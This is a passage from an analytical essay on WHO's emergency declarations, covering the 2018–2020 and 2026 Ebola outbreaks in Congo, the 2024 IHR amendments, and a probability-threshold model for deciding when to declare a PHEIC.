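The Bank's earlier funding makes the declaration look less important. In February, before the PHEIC was declared, the Bank and a pandemic fund had approved up to $80 million, which the World Bank's *Ebola Escalated Response* (2019) describes as over half the cost of the plan then in force. The money announced in August also covered over half of the new, larger plan for July to December, according to the World Bank (2019). Tedros said on the day of the declaration that WHO knew of no donor that had held back money because there was no PHEIC, adding that "if that was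 the excuse, it can no longer be used".

Even with the new money, WHO had received only half of what it needed to keep the response going, Tedros said on 18 October (WHO, 2019). Devex's coverage of WHO's committee meeting that day quotes Steffen as still worried about inadequate funding. The Lancet's confidence that a declaration would produce the missing support was therefore only partly justified.

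The wave of bans the committee had feared did not come. Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to pilgrims from Congo in late July, and on 1 August Rwanda closed its border with Goma for some hours after more cases appeared there. This was far less than in 2014. WHO's repeated warnings may have helped, as may the vaccine and the disease having spread so little beyond the area where it began. The mild result counts against treating a repeat of 2014 as the likely outcome, though a single case cannot show that the fear was unreasonable in June.

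The outbreak slowed after the declaration. Health workers had confirmed about 82 cases a week in the three weeks before it. Over the next three months they confirmed about 53 a week, as the total rose from 2,428 in mid-July to the 3,114 that UN News' *UN Committee says Ebola in DR Congo still an international public health* reported in mid-October. But weekly cases had been falling since mid-May, two months before the declaration. The management of the response also changed. Shortly after the declaration, Congo's president took control of the response from the health minister and gave it to a team of experts, and the minister resigned, according to the Center for Global Development. Nobody can separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the new team.

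Tedros ended the PHEIC on 26 June 2020, as WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* records. The outbreak had caused 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths, making it the second largest Ebola outbreak on record at the time. The virus never became established in a neighbouring country.

### What the delay cost

About three quarters of the deaths happened before the declaration, but that share is weak evidence of how many people an earlier declaration would have saved. The number depends on what the declaration would have changed, and when.

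The June refusal probably did little harm by itself. The outbreak grew by 414 cases and 287 deaths between the June and July meetings, but many of those patients had probably caught the virus before the committee met in June, or would have caught it before new money could pay for anything. Even if a June declaration had brought in all the July funding a month sooner, it could have prevented only some of these deaths and some of the later ones.

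The October refusal could have done far more harm. The outbreak had 216 cases at the time, and 2,148 people died of it afterwards. If a declaration had strengthened the response enough to prevent one in ten of those deaths, it would have saved about 215 lives. The committee was calling for a stronger response and predicted that the situation would get much worse without one. Money would have helped more then than it did nine months later, because there were fewer patients and contacts to find.

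But nobody knows whether one in ten is close to correct. The main obstacles were violence and mistrust, and a PHEIC may not have reduced either. Gostin argued in June 2019 that standard case-finding and vaccination could not succeed under those conditions, and he wanted peacekeepers to protect health workers and diplomats to work to reduce the violence. A declaration might have brought peacekeepers and diplomats, or it might have drawn more attacks. If it had led to bans like those of 2014, it could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

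The virus stayed mostly in Congo, which supports the committee's judgement that the global risk was low. But the refusals may still have done harm, because most of the harm that an earlier response could have prevented was in Congo. The neighbouring countries may also have been in danger. They escaped partly because WHO and its partners spent a year vaccinating those countries' health workers and screening travellers at their borders.

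## Acting before the experts have met: Ebola in Congo and Uganda, 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over a new Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda, two days after health authorities had confirmed it and two days before the Emergency Committee met. In 2018–2019, WHO had taken almost a year to declare a PHEIC over an outbreak in the same part of Congo. Despite the quick declaration, the 2026 outbreak became the second largest Ebola outbreak on record.

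### The search for a middle level

The committees on MERS, Zika and Ebola could only advise for or against a PHEIC. In 2015, an expert panel reviewing WHO's response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic suggested adding an intermediate level, and in 2016 a second review proposed calling it an International Public Health Alert. Governments adopted neither proposal, so the COVID-19 committee faced the same yes-or-no choice when it split evenly in January 2020.

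An intermediate alert might have given the divided members something to agree on. But governments then lost far more time than the committee had, because many waited until WHO used the word "pandemic" in March. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reports that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, noted that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue.

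Reformers therefore wanted a lower level of alert for events that might become emergencies and a higher one for those that might become pandemics. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) describes a proposal to divide the PHEIC into three levels. Level 1 would mean a high-risk outbreak in one country that could spread abroad, level 2 limited spread in several countries, and level 3 large clusters in several countries with continuing local transmission. Congo's outbreak would have been at level 1 in October 2018. Because the scale measures detected spread, it grades an outbreak that is spreading undetected too low.

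A draft of the 2024 amendments contained a simpler idea, the "early action alert", which would have let the Director-General send governments information and non-binding advice about an event that he or she had decided was not a PHEIC. This would have suited MERS, since its committee already gave advice each time MERS was not declared a PHEIC. Negotiators dropped the alert. To explain why, Berman and Sharma point to governments' usual reluctance to share information about outbreaks, which the treatment of South Africa after it detected the Omicron variant of COVID-19 had reinforced.

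Governments did adopt the louder alarm. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions, or in the first three cases is at high risk of meeting them:

- it spreads widely to and within several countries
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society

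The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as an ordinary PHEIC. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, write that the new power brings WHO's alerts into line with what member states expect. They also say the talks were close to collapse when governments adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of the assembly. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, so the Ebola outbreak of 2026 was their first test.

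The new top level also changes what an ordinary PHEIC means. In 2019 the committee's chair struggled to explain why a "regional emergency" deserved WHO's only level of alert. In 2026 Tedros could declare a PHEIC and say in the same sentence that it was not a pandemic emergency. That probably makes an ordinary PHEIC easier to declare, though governments may find it easier to ignore now that it is only the second-highest level.

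### How ten confirmed cases pointed to hundreds

The earliest known suspected patient, a 59-year-old man in Ituri province, fell ill on 24 April and died three days later. Health authorities first heard of the outbreak through social media on 5 May, after 50 people had died (Asadu, 2026, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*). On 15 May they confirmed that the cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. Doctors had seen it in only two earlier outbreaks, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment.

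Tedros's declaration, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reports that as of 16 May, Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two more patients had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, after travelling from Congo. WHO thought this pointed to "a potentially much larger outbreak".

Eight of the first 13 samples (62%) were positive. When health workers test widely in a small outbreak, most samples come back negative, because most people with a fever have malaria or something else. A rate this high suggests that they have reached only the most obvious patients. If 62% of the 246 suspected cases had Ebola, there were about 150 real cases. With so few samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 86%, which gives roughly 80 to 210 cases. Testing the most likely patients first would also have inflated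 the rate. But even if that bias doubled the low estimate, there were still about 40 cases, five times as many as laboratories had confirmed.

The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, so the virus had probably been carried out of Congo twice. Few people with Ebola make such a journey. If, for illustration, one infected person in a hundred reached Kampala and was diagnosed there, two such patients would imply about 200 infections in Congo. An estimate from two patients could be several times too high or too low, but two separate patients would very rarely reach Kampala from an outbreak of eight people.

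Estimating from the deaths gives a similar number. The two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks killed 30% and 50% of known patients, according to WHO. At those rates, 80 deaths imply that between 160 and 270 people had fallen ill early enough to die by mid-May, and others would have caught the virus since. Some of the 80 may have died of other diseases, while some Ebola deaths had surely gone unreported.

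These estimates are rough, but they would go wrong for different reasons, so their agreement on a figure in the hundreds is fairly convincing. Another sign was that four health workers had died with symptoms suggesting Ebola, which often happens when clinics treat patients without recognising the disease. Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told the Science Media Centre that so many suspected cases before the first confirmation suggested the virus had already been spreading.

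The declaration at first wrongly listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, about 1,000 kilometres from the centre of the outbreak. The national laboratory retested the patient and found no Bundibugyo virus, and WHO corrected its statement the same day. The Associated Press had already reported the case as a possible sign of wider spread. The mistake did not undermine the decision, because the patients in Kampala were enough to show international spread and none of the other evidence depended on the Kinshasa case. Anyone who acts this early should expect some of the facts to be wrong, and should check that the conclusion would still hold if any one of them turned out to be false.

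### Declaring first and consulting afterwards

Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, declared the PHEIC, and then convened the committee. He told reporters on 20 May that no Director-General had done this before, and that he had acted because of "the need for urgent action" (WHO (2026)).

It was probably lawful for Tedros to declare the emergency before the committee met, though Article 12 gives some support to his critics too. When the affected governments agree, the committee's task is to recommend measures, which implies that the declaration can come first. But the Director-General must also consider the committee's advice, and Think Global Health's *Reforming WHO* calls the omission of this advice "particularly striking" for that reason. Tedros's declaration lists the evidence and risks he considered, and the list does not include the committee's advice.

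Tedros issued "WHO advice" with the declaration but waited for the committee to meet before making formal temporary recommendations. The committee met on 19 May under Lucille Blumberg, a professor at the University of Pretoria, and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros issued the recommendations on 22 May. According to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), they included tracing contacts, protecting health workers and screening departing travellers, and they advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to people from the affected countries.

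The committee met two days after the declaration, so declaring first saved about two days. It also removed the risk that the committee would say no, which probably mattered more. Divided or reluctant committees had delayed the COVID-19 declaration by eight days and the previous Congo declaration by nine months.

### The epidemic after the declaration

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths in Congo |
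|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 80 suspected |
| 20 May | 51 | 139 suspected |
| 3 June | 344 | 60 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 24 November | More than 12,000 | More than 5,900 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

Most of these figures come from WHO. The 3 June figures come from *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (Nachega, Mbala-Kingebeni, Mulangu and colleagues, 2026), and the 24 November figures come from Xinhua.

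Confirmed cases doubled about every three weeks between early June and late August, partly because testing improved and laboratories cleared backlogs. New cases then fell from about 94 a day in the second half of August to about 62 a day in the second half of November. That is still more than 400 a week, and WHO describes transmission as "high and sustained", with active spread in 44 of the 69 affected health zones.

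The record is much better outside Congo. Uganda had 20 cases and two deaths, found no new cases after 16 July, and completed the 42 days of monitoring needed to end its outbreak on 27 August. WHO's emergency committee praised Uganda's rapid control and called the outbreak's growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern" (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, WHO, 2026). France had one case, and Germany treated two patients who had caught the virus in Congo. Kenya and Nigeria also had confirmed cases, but by 20 November neither had reported any new ones for two weeks and both had begun their 42-day monitoring periods (WHO, 2026).

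Several governments ignored the advice on travel. Within days of the declaration, the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of their nationality. Canada suspended immigration documents for 90 days for residents of the same countries, and linked this to the football World Cup. South Sudan had no confirmed cases, though it borders the affected region. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenya's health authorities, but a Kenyan court suspended the plan.

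Khabook argues on Völkerrechtsblog that blanket bans like these are hard to reconcile with Article 43 of the Regulations, which rules out extra measures if a less restrictive one would protect people equally well. Khabook cites studies of past outbreaks in which travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease but did not prevent it. The bans partly confirm the 2019 committee's fears, though frightened governments might have imposed them without a declaration, as in 2014.

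### Why a quick alarm did not contain it

Most of the delay came before the outbreak was detected. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous viruses, told reporters on 20 May that it had probably started "a couple of months ago". If cases were doubling every three weeks, two months of undetected spread would have made the outbreak about seven times larger. Tedros saved two days by not waiting for the committee, and in that time the outbreak would have grown by about 7%. The true doubling time may have been longer, but the two months would still have mattered far more than the two days.

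Health Policy Watch reported several reasons for the late detection. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri. The usual Ebola test detects the Zaire species, which causes most outbreaks in Congo, and it missed Bundibugyo. The only laboratory in the country that could test for Bundibugyo was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away by road. A negative result from the usual test was probably worse than no result, because it gave doctors a reason to stop suspecting Ebola.

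The fighting has made the outbreak hard to control since then. More than 100,000 people had recently fled their homes when Tedros declared the emergency, and by August about a million displaced people were living in Ituri. Without a vaccine, stopping Ebola depends on finding everyone a patient may have infected and checking on them daily for 21 days. On 26 August health workers saw 22,091 of the 26,850 people on their lists, or 82%, short of the 95% target. The lists were also incomplete. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that many patients had no link to any known chain of infection. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks to mid-November, 452 died outside treatment centres, where they could infect relatives and anyone who prepared the body for burial.

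No vaccine had been proven to work against Bundibugyo, so responders lacked the main tool of 2018–2019, and WHO's new duty to help countries obtain vaccines was of little use. In May WHO expected doses of the most promising candidate to be available in six to nine months. In late August health workers in Congo began receiving Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species, though nobody knew whether it protected people against Bundibugyo.

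The missing vaccine cannot be the whole explanation, because Uganda faced the same virus with the same tools and stopped it at 20 cases. Uganda had no war in the affected area, and it started with a few patients whose infections it could trace to Congo, rather than hundreds whom nobody had counted. Its government also postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. Isolation and contact tracing can evidently stop Bundibugyo if they start early and health workers can reach people.

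The effect of the aid cuts is harder to judge. Khabook writes that thousands of community health workers lost their jobs after the United States cancelled about 80% of its aid agency's global health awards, and that American officials discovered the outbreak late because these workers were gone. When reporters asked Tedros about the cuts, he said it would be "very difficult to associate it with funding alone" and pointed to the conflict and the unsuitable tests. Both may be right. More money would not have made the standard test detect Bundibugyo, but local health workers might have noticed a cluster of deaths before 50 people had died. The cuts also clearly hurt the response, since WHO had to reduce programmes in both countries.

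### Comparing the two Congo outbreaks

| | 2018–2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the official report or confirmation to the PHEIC | 350 days | 2 days |
| Cases when WHO declared | 2,522 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |
| Vaccine | Yes | None proven |
| Total cases | 3,470 | 12,550 in Congo by 2 December |

The dates and totals of two outbreaks cannot show what either declaration did, or that late declarations work better. Tedros declared quickly in 2026 partly because the outbreak already looked large and there was no vaccine, and those are also reasons to expect a worse result. The virus, the fighting and the funding differed too.

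The comparison counts against the claim made in 2019 that an early declaration would itself produce the money and political support Congo needed. In 2026 the declaration was about as early as it could be, but months later the response was still short of money and security. The response might have been even worse without the declaration.

### Whether the declaration helped

The Independent Panel defended Tedros for going ahead without the committee, saying his decision reflected "the gravity of the situation and the need for immediate global mobilization", according to Advisory Board (2026). WHO then released $3.9 million from its emergency fund, and the European Union gave €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. But WHO can use its own fund without a PHEIC, and a large Ebola outbreak would have brought some European aid anyway.

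The case for the declaration is stronger outside Congo. WHO told neighbouring countries to treat even one suspected patient as an emergency and to investigate within 24 hours. Between mid-May and late August it followed up 76 reports of possible Ebola in 23 countries and territories, and ruled out 70 of them. Through early December, no other country was known to have an epidemic anything like Congo's. A PHEIC gives health ministries a reason to prepare before their first case, and this may have helped Kenya and Nigeria. But the confirmation of Ebola in Kampala would have alarmed the region even without the declaration, and Uganda had already found its first patients when the declaration was made.

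Sceptics can point to WHO's 2024 declaration of an mpox emergency. Asadu recalls that experts said it did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to African countries quickly. Nachega and colleagues argue that "short-term emergency mobilisation" cannot fix many of the weaknesses behind the epidemic, such as mistrust, conflict and poor laboratories, and that responses tend to surge and then fade when the world loses interest. The figures from Congo fit this view. The Ebola declaration probably did a little good, mostly by putting other countries on alert, but it could do little about what was driving the epidemic.

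The declaration was still reasonable, because the outbreak plainly met the definition on 17 May, WHO advised against the most harmful reactions, and waiting would have gained almost nothing. If the alarm came late, the delay was in the clinics and laboratories of Ituri, and changing how WHO declares emergencies would not have removed it.

### The risk of the precedent

Skipping the committee is easiest to defend when the evidence is as strong as it was here, and the next Director-General to do it may have a weaker case. A committee that meets before a declaration can prevent a mistake, but one that meets two days afterwards can correct it only by contradicting WHO in public, calling off an alarm that governments have already acted on, and embarrassing the official who chose its members. Blumberg said that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the outbreak was a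 PHEIC. The members may well have reached the same view without any pressure, but their agreement is weaker evidence that Tedros was right than the same advice would have been on 16 May.

Think Global Health also describes a "race to respond" in which WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, issued announcements within hours of each other. If agencies compete to be seen leading, a Director-General who can declare alone will be tempted to declare first. Africa CDC was still consulting its own expert group about a continental emergency when WHO declared, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026).

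The committee can improve a declaration as well as approve it. In 2016 the Zika committee worked out that the emergency was the unexplained cluster of birth defects, not the virus, which a Director-General acting alone might not have done. The Ebola outbreak did not need that work, because a laboratory had identified the virus and it was already known to be deadly.

A sensible rule would let the director-general declare an emergency without the committee only when the affected governments agree, the evidence would still meet the definition if any one item proved wrong, and even a few days' delay could lead to deaths. The committee should then meet within days and publish its own reasons, including any dissent. The declaration of May 2026 easily met the first two conditions. It is less clear that it met the third, because the committee was able to meet within two days, and Tedros could have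 asked it to meet on the day the laboratory results came in.

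## Deciding how sure to be: the costs of false and missed alarms

The International Health Regulations do not specify how likely a threat must be before the Director-General declares a PHEIC. Even so, any decision to declare an emergency or not implies a probability threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm false and missed alarms do.

### The threshold probability

The calculation needs four quantities:

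- p, the probability that the threat is real
- B, the loss that a declaration averts if the threat is real
- K, the cost of declaring, whether or not the threat is real
- F, the extra cost of declaring if the threat proves false

B, K and F must be measured in the same unit, such as lives or money. K might include lost trade and attention taken from other diseases, and F might include lost trust.

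If the threat is real, declaring gains B − K. If it is not, declaring loses K + F. Weighting each result by its probability gives:

expected gain from declaring = p × (B − K) − (1 − p) × (K + F)

Declaring has the better expected outcome when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > (K + F) / (B + F)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that K is 5 and F is 10. The threshold then depends on B:

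| Loss averted if the threat is real (B) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 4 | None: declaring never pays |

With B at 100, a Director-General should declare at probabilities as low as 14%, where about six in seven declarations would be false alarms.

In the last row, B is smaller than K, so declaring does more harm than good even if the threat is certainly real. The Emergency Committee implied this about Ebola in April 2019, when it saw "no added benefit" in a declaration. That claim could be true however dangerous the outbreak was, because it is only about what a declaration can do.

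B is the loss that a declaration could prevent, which is easy to confuse with the size of the threat. If an epidemic would kill a million people with or without a declaration, B is zero. Craig and colleagues list the lack of a vaccine and the fighting in eastern Congo among the reasons the 2026 Ebola outbreak justified a PHEIC. Both made the outbreak more dangerous but also limited what any response could achieve. These conditions are reasons to declare only if they increase the loss that a declaration could prevent.

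Medicine and weather forecasting use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version, in which treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the net gain from treating a sick patient and harm is the net loss from treating a healthy one. Replacing benefit with B − K and harm with K + F gives the formula above. Forecasters leave out F, so their threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

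Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have rarely used the model, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they use in practice. One reason they give is double counting, which is also an easy mistake to make with outbreaks. Suppose a new virus has a 50% chance of being able to spread steadily between people. If it can, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which a declaration would avert a loss of 500. If "real" means that the virus can spread, the 50% chance is above the 14% threshold for an average B of 100. If "real" means a disaster, the overall chance is 10%, which is above the 3% threshold for a B of 500. Both comparisons favour declaring. But someone who compares the 10% chance of disaster with the 14% threshold will wrongly decide to wait, because they have counted the low chance of a disaster twice.

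### Declaring now or waiting

The Director-General can also wait for better evidence. Suppose that evidence will soon settle whether the threat is real, and that a share d of the benefit survives the delay. Someone who waits will declare only if the threat is real, so waiting has an expected gain of p × (d × B − K). Declaring now is better when:

p × B × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × (K + F)

The left side is the benefit lost by waiting if the threat is real, and the right side is the cost avoided by waiting if it is not. With B at 100, K at 5 and F at 10, the threshold for declaring at once is 43% if 80% of the benefit survives the delay, and 16% if only 20% survives. If so little survives that a late declaration would not be worthwhile, the threshold returns to 14%.

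In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) consider someone who has planned an event for Saturday, sees a bad forecast on Thursday, and must choose whether to cancel or wait for Friday's forecast. Cancelling on Thursday makes sense only if it is cheaper than cancelling on Friday. The organiser also needs to estimate how likely Friday's forecast is to lead to cancellation, and how likely bad weather is if it doesn't. A committee that postpones a decision similarly needs to estimate what it will learn by waiting and how reliable that information will be.

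Whether to wait also depends on how likely the evidence is to arrive. Suppose p is 30% and a delayed declaration would keep 80% of the benefit. Declaring now has an expected gain of 18, compared with 22.5 for waiting for decisive evidence. But if the evidence has only an even chance of arriving, the expected gain from waiting falls to about 17, and declaring now is slightly better. The MERS committee's approach had this weakness, because governments were slow to share the data the committee was waiting for.

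Investigating also has a cost, so some threats are too unlikely to be worth investigating. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for doctors, a lower one for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without testing. In the example where 80% of the benefit survives, if investigating an outbreak costs 1.5, the best choice is to do nothing below 2%, investigate between 2% and 39%, and declare immediately above 39%.

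Acting early can keep options open, which is a reason people often give for waiting. Van Wijnbergen (2021), in *Lockdowns as options*, argues that because death is irreversible, delaying infections has extra value when a vaccine may be coming. The argument is stronger when a vaccine is more likely and its effectiveness is less uncertain. A declaration is a much weaker measure than a lockdown, but if it slows an outbreak at all, it has some of the same value.

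### When the declaration produces the evidence

The calculation for waiting assumes that evidence arrives whether or not anyone declares an emergency. With Zika, the committee wanted a declaration partly to get that evidence collected. If governments will collect the data only after a declaration, waiting takes time without producing the evidence.

A declaration that brings in useful evidence has a benefit even if the threat proves false. If that evidence is worth V, the threshold becomes (K + F − V) / (B + F). With the original numbers and a V of 4, the threshold falls from 14% to 10%. If B is 8 instead, it falls from 83% to 61%. The evidence therefore lowers the threshold most when the declaration would otherwise achieve little.

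COVID-19 is a possible example. Jee (2020), a committee member, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that WHO proposed a response plan four days after the declaration, and that faster research was one of the plan's three main strategies. WHO would surely have wanted research into a new coronavirus anyway, so only part of that effort counts toward V.

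How much evidence is worth depends on whether it could change what people do. Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, worked this out for foot-and-mouth disease, which led Britain to cull about 7 million animals in 2001. They compared four culling policies under three models of how far the disease spreads between farms, counting only the value of the animals lost. These are the results for the two best policies:

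| Model of spread | Cull infected farms and their dangerous contacts | Also cull neighbouring farms |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly short distances | £55 million | £82 million |
| As estimated from the 2001 outbreak | £1,901 million | £1,162 million |
| Longer distances, with few cases in crowded areas | £221 million | £221 million |

The narrower cull is at least as good in two of the three models, but if all three are equally likely, the wider cull is the better choice because it wastes at most £27 million and could save £739 million. On these figures, it remains the better choice as long as the 2001 model is at least 4% as likely as the short-distance model. Experts who voted only on which model was most likely could easily miss this.

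If the models are equally likely, knowing the right one before acting would save an average of £61 million, or 11% of the expected cost. Research to identify the right model could therefore be worth at most that much, minus the cost of letting the disease spread while researchers work. Shea and colleagues recommend starting with the best available policy and planning in advance how to change it as results come in. The three-month limit on temporary recommendations would suit this approach well if each set came with a statement of what evidence would change it.

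### Whose costs and benefits count

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A patient who takes a risky drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, but an emergency declaration may protect many countries while travel bans hurt mainly one. Suppose the affected country bears all of K and F but receives only a fifth of the benefit, so its own B is 20. Its threshold is then 50%, compared with 14% for the world as a whole. At a probability of 30%, declaring is worthwhile for the world but not for that country. Compensating the country would bring the two thresholds closer and give governments less reason to hide outbreaks.

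People can also disagree about how much a given harm matters, and more data on the virus will not settle that. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for this in their model, since some patients mind the side effects of a treatment more than others do. If someone gives the harms of an alarm twice as much weight, the 14% threshold rises to 25%.

Mullen and colleagues want Emergency Committees to ignore political and social consequences, arguing that members lack the expertise to judge them and that the Regulations give committees no authority to do so. The first point is reasonable, because virologists have no special skill in predicting which governments will close their borders. But choosing a sensible threshold requires some estimate of K and F. If the committee leaves them out, the Director-General must estimate them, and Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider interference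 with traffic. Some political and social consequences, such as health workers held up at a closed border, are also medical.

A Lancet comment, as summarised by MedicalBrief, warned that delaying a declaration could give governments and donors a false sense of security, because they might conclude that WHO did not consider the situation an emergency. If so, one benefit of declaring is avoiding that complacency. The effect would be strongest when a committee has met publicly and declined to declare, which weakens the argument that a meeting does good whatever it decides.

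False alarms may make people less likely to heed the next warning, and F should include this harm. Roulston and Smith (2004) show that a forecaster whose audience reacts this way can do better by setting the warning threshold above the simple ratio of cost to loss.

### When nobody can agree on a probability

The most common objection to this kind of reasoning is that the numbers are made up. Nobody could have calculated the probability that Zika caused microcephaly from past cases, and experts may be unable to agree on a figure or even on the possible causes, a situation philosophers call deep uncertainty.

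Experts can disagree widely about p and still agree on the decision, because it depends only on whether p is above the threshold. If careful experts give figures from 20% to 70% and the threshold is 14%, they can all support declaring. If their figures run from 5% to 60%, the calculation does not settle the decision, but it shows that they need to work out whether p is above 14%. Disagreement about B, the loss that a declaration averts, also matters only when it changes the decision. If one person puts B at 100 and another puts it at 8, their thresholds are 14% and 83%. They will disagree about declaring at any probability between the two, and studying the virus more closely will not help them.

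Under a worst-case rule, decision-makers ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a real threat causes a loss of 200 if nobody declares an emergency. With the original numbers, a declaration reduces this to 105, so they would declare even if the chance that the threat is real were one in a million. Applying the rule to every odd cluster of illnesses would lead to one emergency declaration after another.

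Defenders can reply that the rule should cover only threats backed by credible evidence. This helps, but deciding what is credible means setting a rough minimum probability after all. The rule is also unclear when the worst case of declaring is terrible too. In 2019, Ebola could conceivably have spread across Africa because WHO did not declare an emergency, or because a declaration led to bans that kept health workers out.

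A less extreme rule minimises the largest possible regret. If the benefit of declaring, B, is 100, a missed alarm forgoes a net gain of 95 and a false alarm wastes 15, so one should declare. If B is 8, the figures are 3 and 15, so one should not. The answer depends on how much a declaration would achieve, but it is the same answer one would get by assuming a 50% chance that the threat is real, which is far too high for most scares.

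The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative. Its core idea, according to Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, is that it is sometimes appropriate to take preventive action instead of waiting for more information. The threshold calculation also supports acting early whenever delay would destroy much of the benefit. Stronger versions of the principle differ from the threshold calculation because they call for precautions against a serious possible harm regardless of how probable it is.

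Critics object that such versions are incoherent, because precautions can also cause serious harm. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel replies that any version must specify a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution that fit together. The version must not also recommend against its own precaution, and people applying it must choose cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

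The larvicide suspected in Brazil shows how the first condition works. If the evidence against it had been as good as the evidence against Zika, acting on unproven links would have meant both adding more larvicide to drinking water and no longer adding any. If the evidence against the larvicide was much weaker, the treatment could have continued under a stricter standard, but only if the evidence against Zika met that standard too.

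Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply fully succeeds. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is an incoherent decision rule. Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects his argument in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. One of Boyer-Kassem's objections concerns whether people can compare all the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's argument to cases where people can neither compare all these values nor rank every possibility by likelihood. Even if the principle fails as a complete theory of choice, Steel's two conditions are useful in a health emergency because they identify precautions that could do harm.

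Decision-makers can also take disasters more seriously without ignoring probability. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. To keep average losses lowest, a forecaster with moderate skill should accept false alarms on 8% of the days when nothing happens, but to limit losses in the worst months, that rate should rise to 23%. On Stephenson's assumptions about skill, the higher rate raises the share of events caught from a little under half to about three quarters.

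An institution that could not recover from one very large loss has good reason to choose the second policy. But Stephenson's forecaster knows how often the hazard occurs and gets frequent feedback. WHO has neither advantage with new diseases, so the 23% is not a target for PHEICs. The result shows only that someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophe should tolerate more false alarms than the basic formula allows.

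### The four health decisions in the model

| Decision | Main dispute | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Zika, 2016 | Whether the virus caused the birth defects, and whether they had increased | p |
| MERS, 2013–2015 | Whether the virus could spread steadily between people, and whether waiting was safe | p and d |
| Ebola, 2018–2019 | Whether a declaration would help, and whether it would lead to bans | B and K |
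| Ebola, 2026 | Whether to wait for the committee | d |

With Zika, p was uncertain, but F was low because many of the precautions were worth taking anyway, and d was low because women would go on catching the virus during any delay. Even a modest p is then enough if B is large. Pillinger's complaint that WHO had recommended no emergency measures was really about B.

For MERS, d was high because signs of easier spread would have appeared within weeks, so a higher threshold was reasonable. The threshold was lower in early June 2015, when South Korea's cases were multiplying.

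In eastern Congo, p was close to 100% by any sensible definition of the threat, so F drops out of the calculation and the rule is to declare an emergency if B exceeds K. Both sides were arguing about whether it did, but neither offered a serious estimate of B or K.

In 2026 the committee was unlikely to learn anything in two days that would change the decision. If that delay lost 7% of the benefit, in line with the outbreak's later growth, the illustrative numbers give a threshold of 68% for declaring at once, and p was higher than that. The threshold is high because so short a delay loses little of the benefit, so a Director-General with weaker evidence should usually wait two days and ask the committee.

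The hantavirus outbreak that month differed from Ebola in both p and B. Hantavirus had never spread widely between people, as Craig and colleagues explain, so a large epidemic was improbable, and a PHEIC could have prevented little more than ordinary work with the ship's passengers would.

### Whether committees have been consistent

If committees followed one rule, similar evidence would lead to similar advice unless the costs or benefits differed. Two studies of their published statements suggest that they did not apply even the legal criteria consistently.

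Mullen and colleagues found that committees interpreted each criterion differently. During the H1N1, polio and West African Ebola emergencies, the need for international coordination counted in favour of declaring a PHEIC. During an earlier, smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018, the committee also wanted the whole international community to support the response, but advised against a PHEIC because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive". In 2016, another committee found that yellow fever threatened other countries and needed more international support, but it also advised against a PHEIC.

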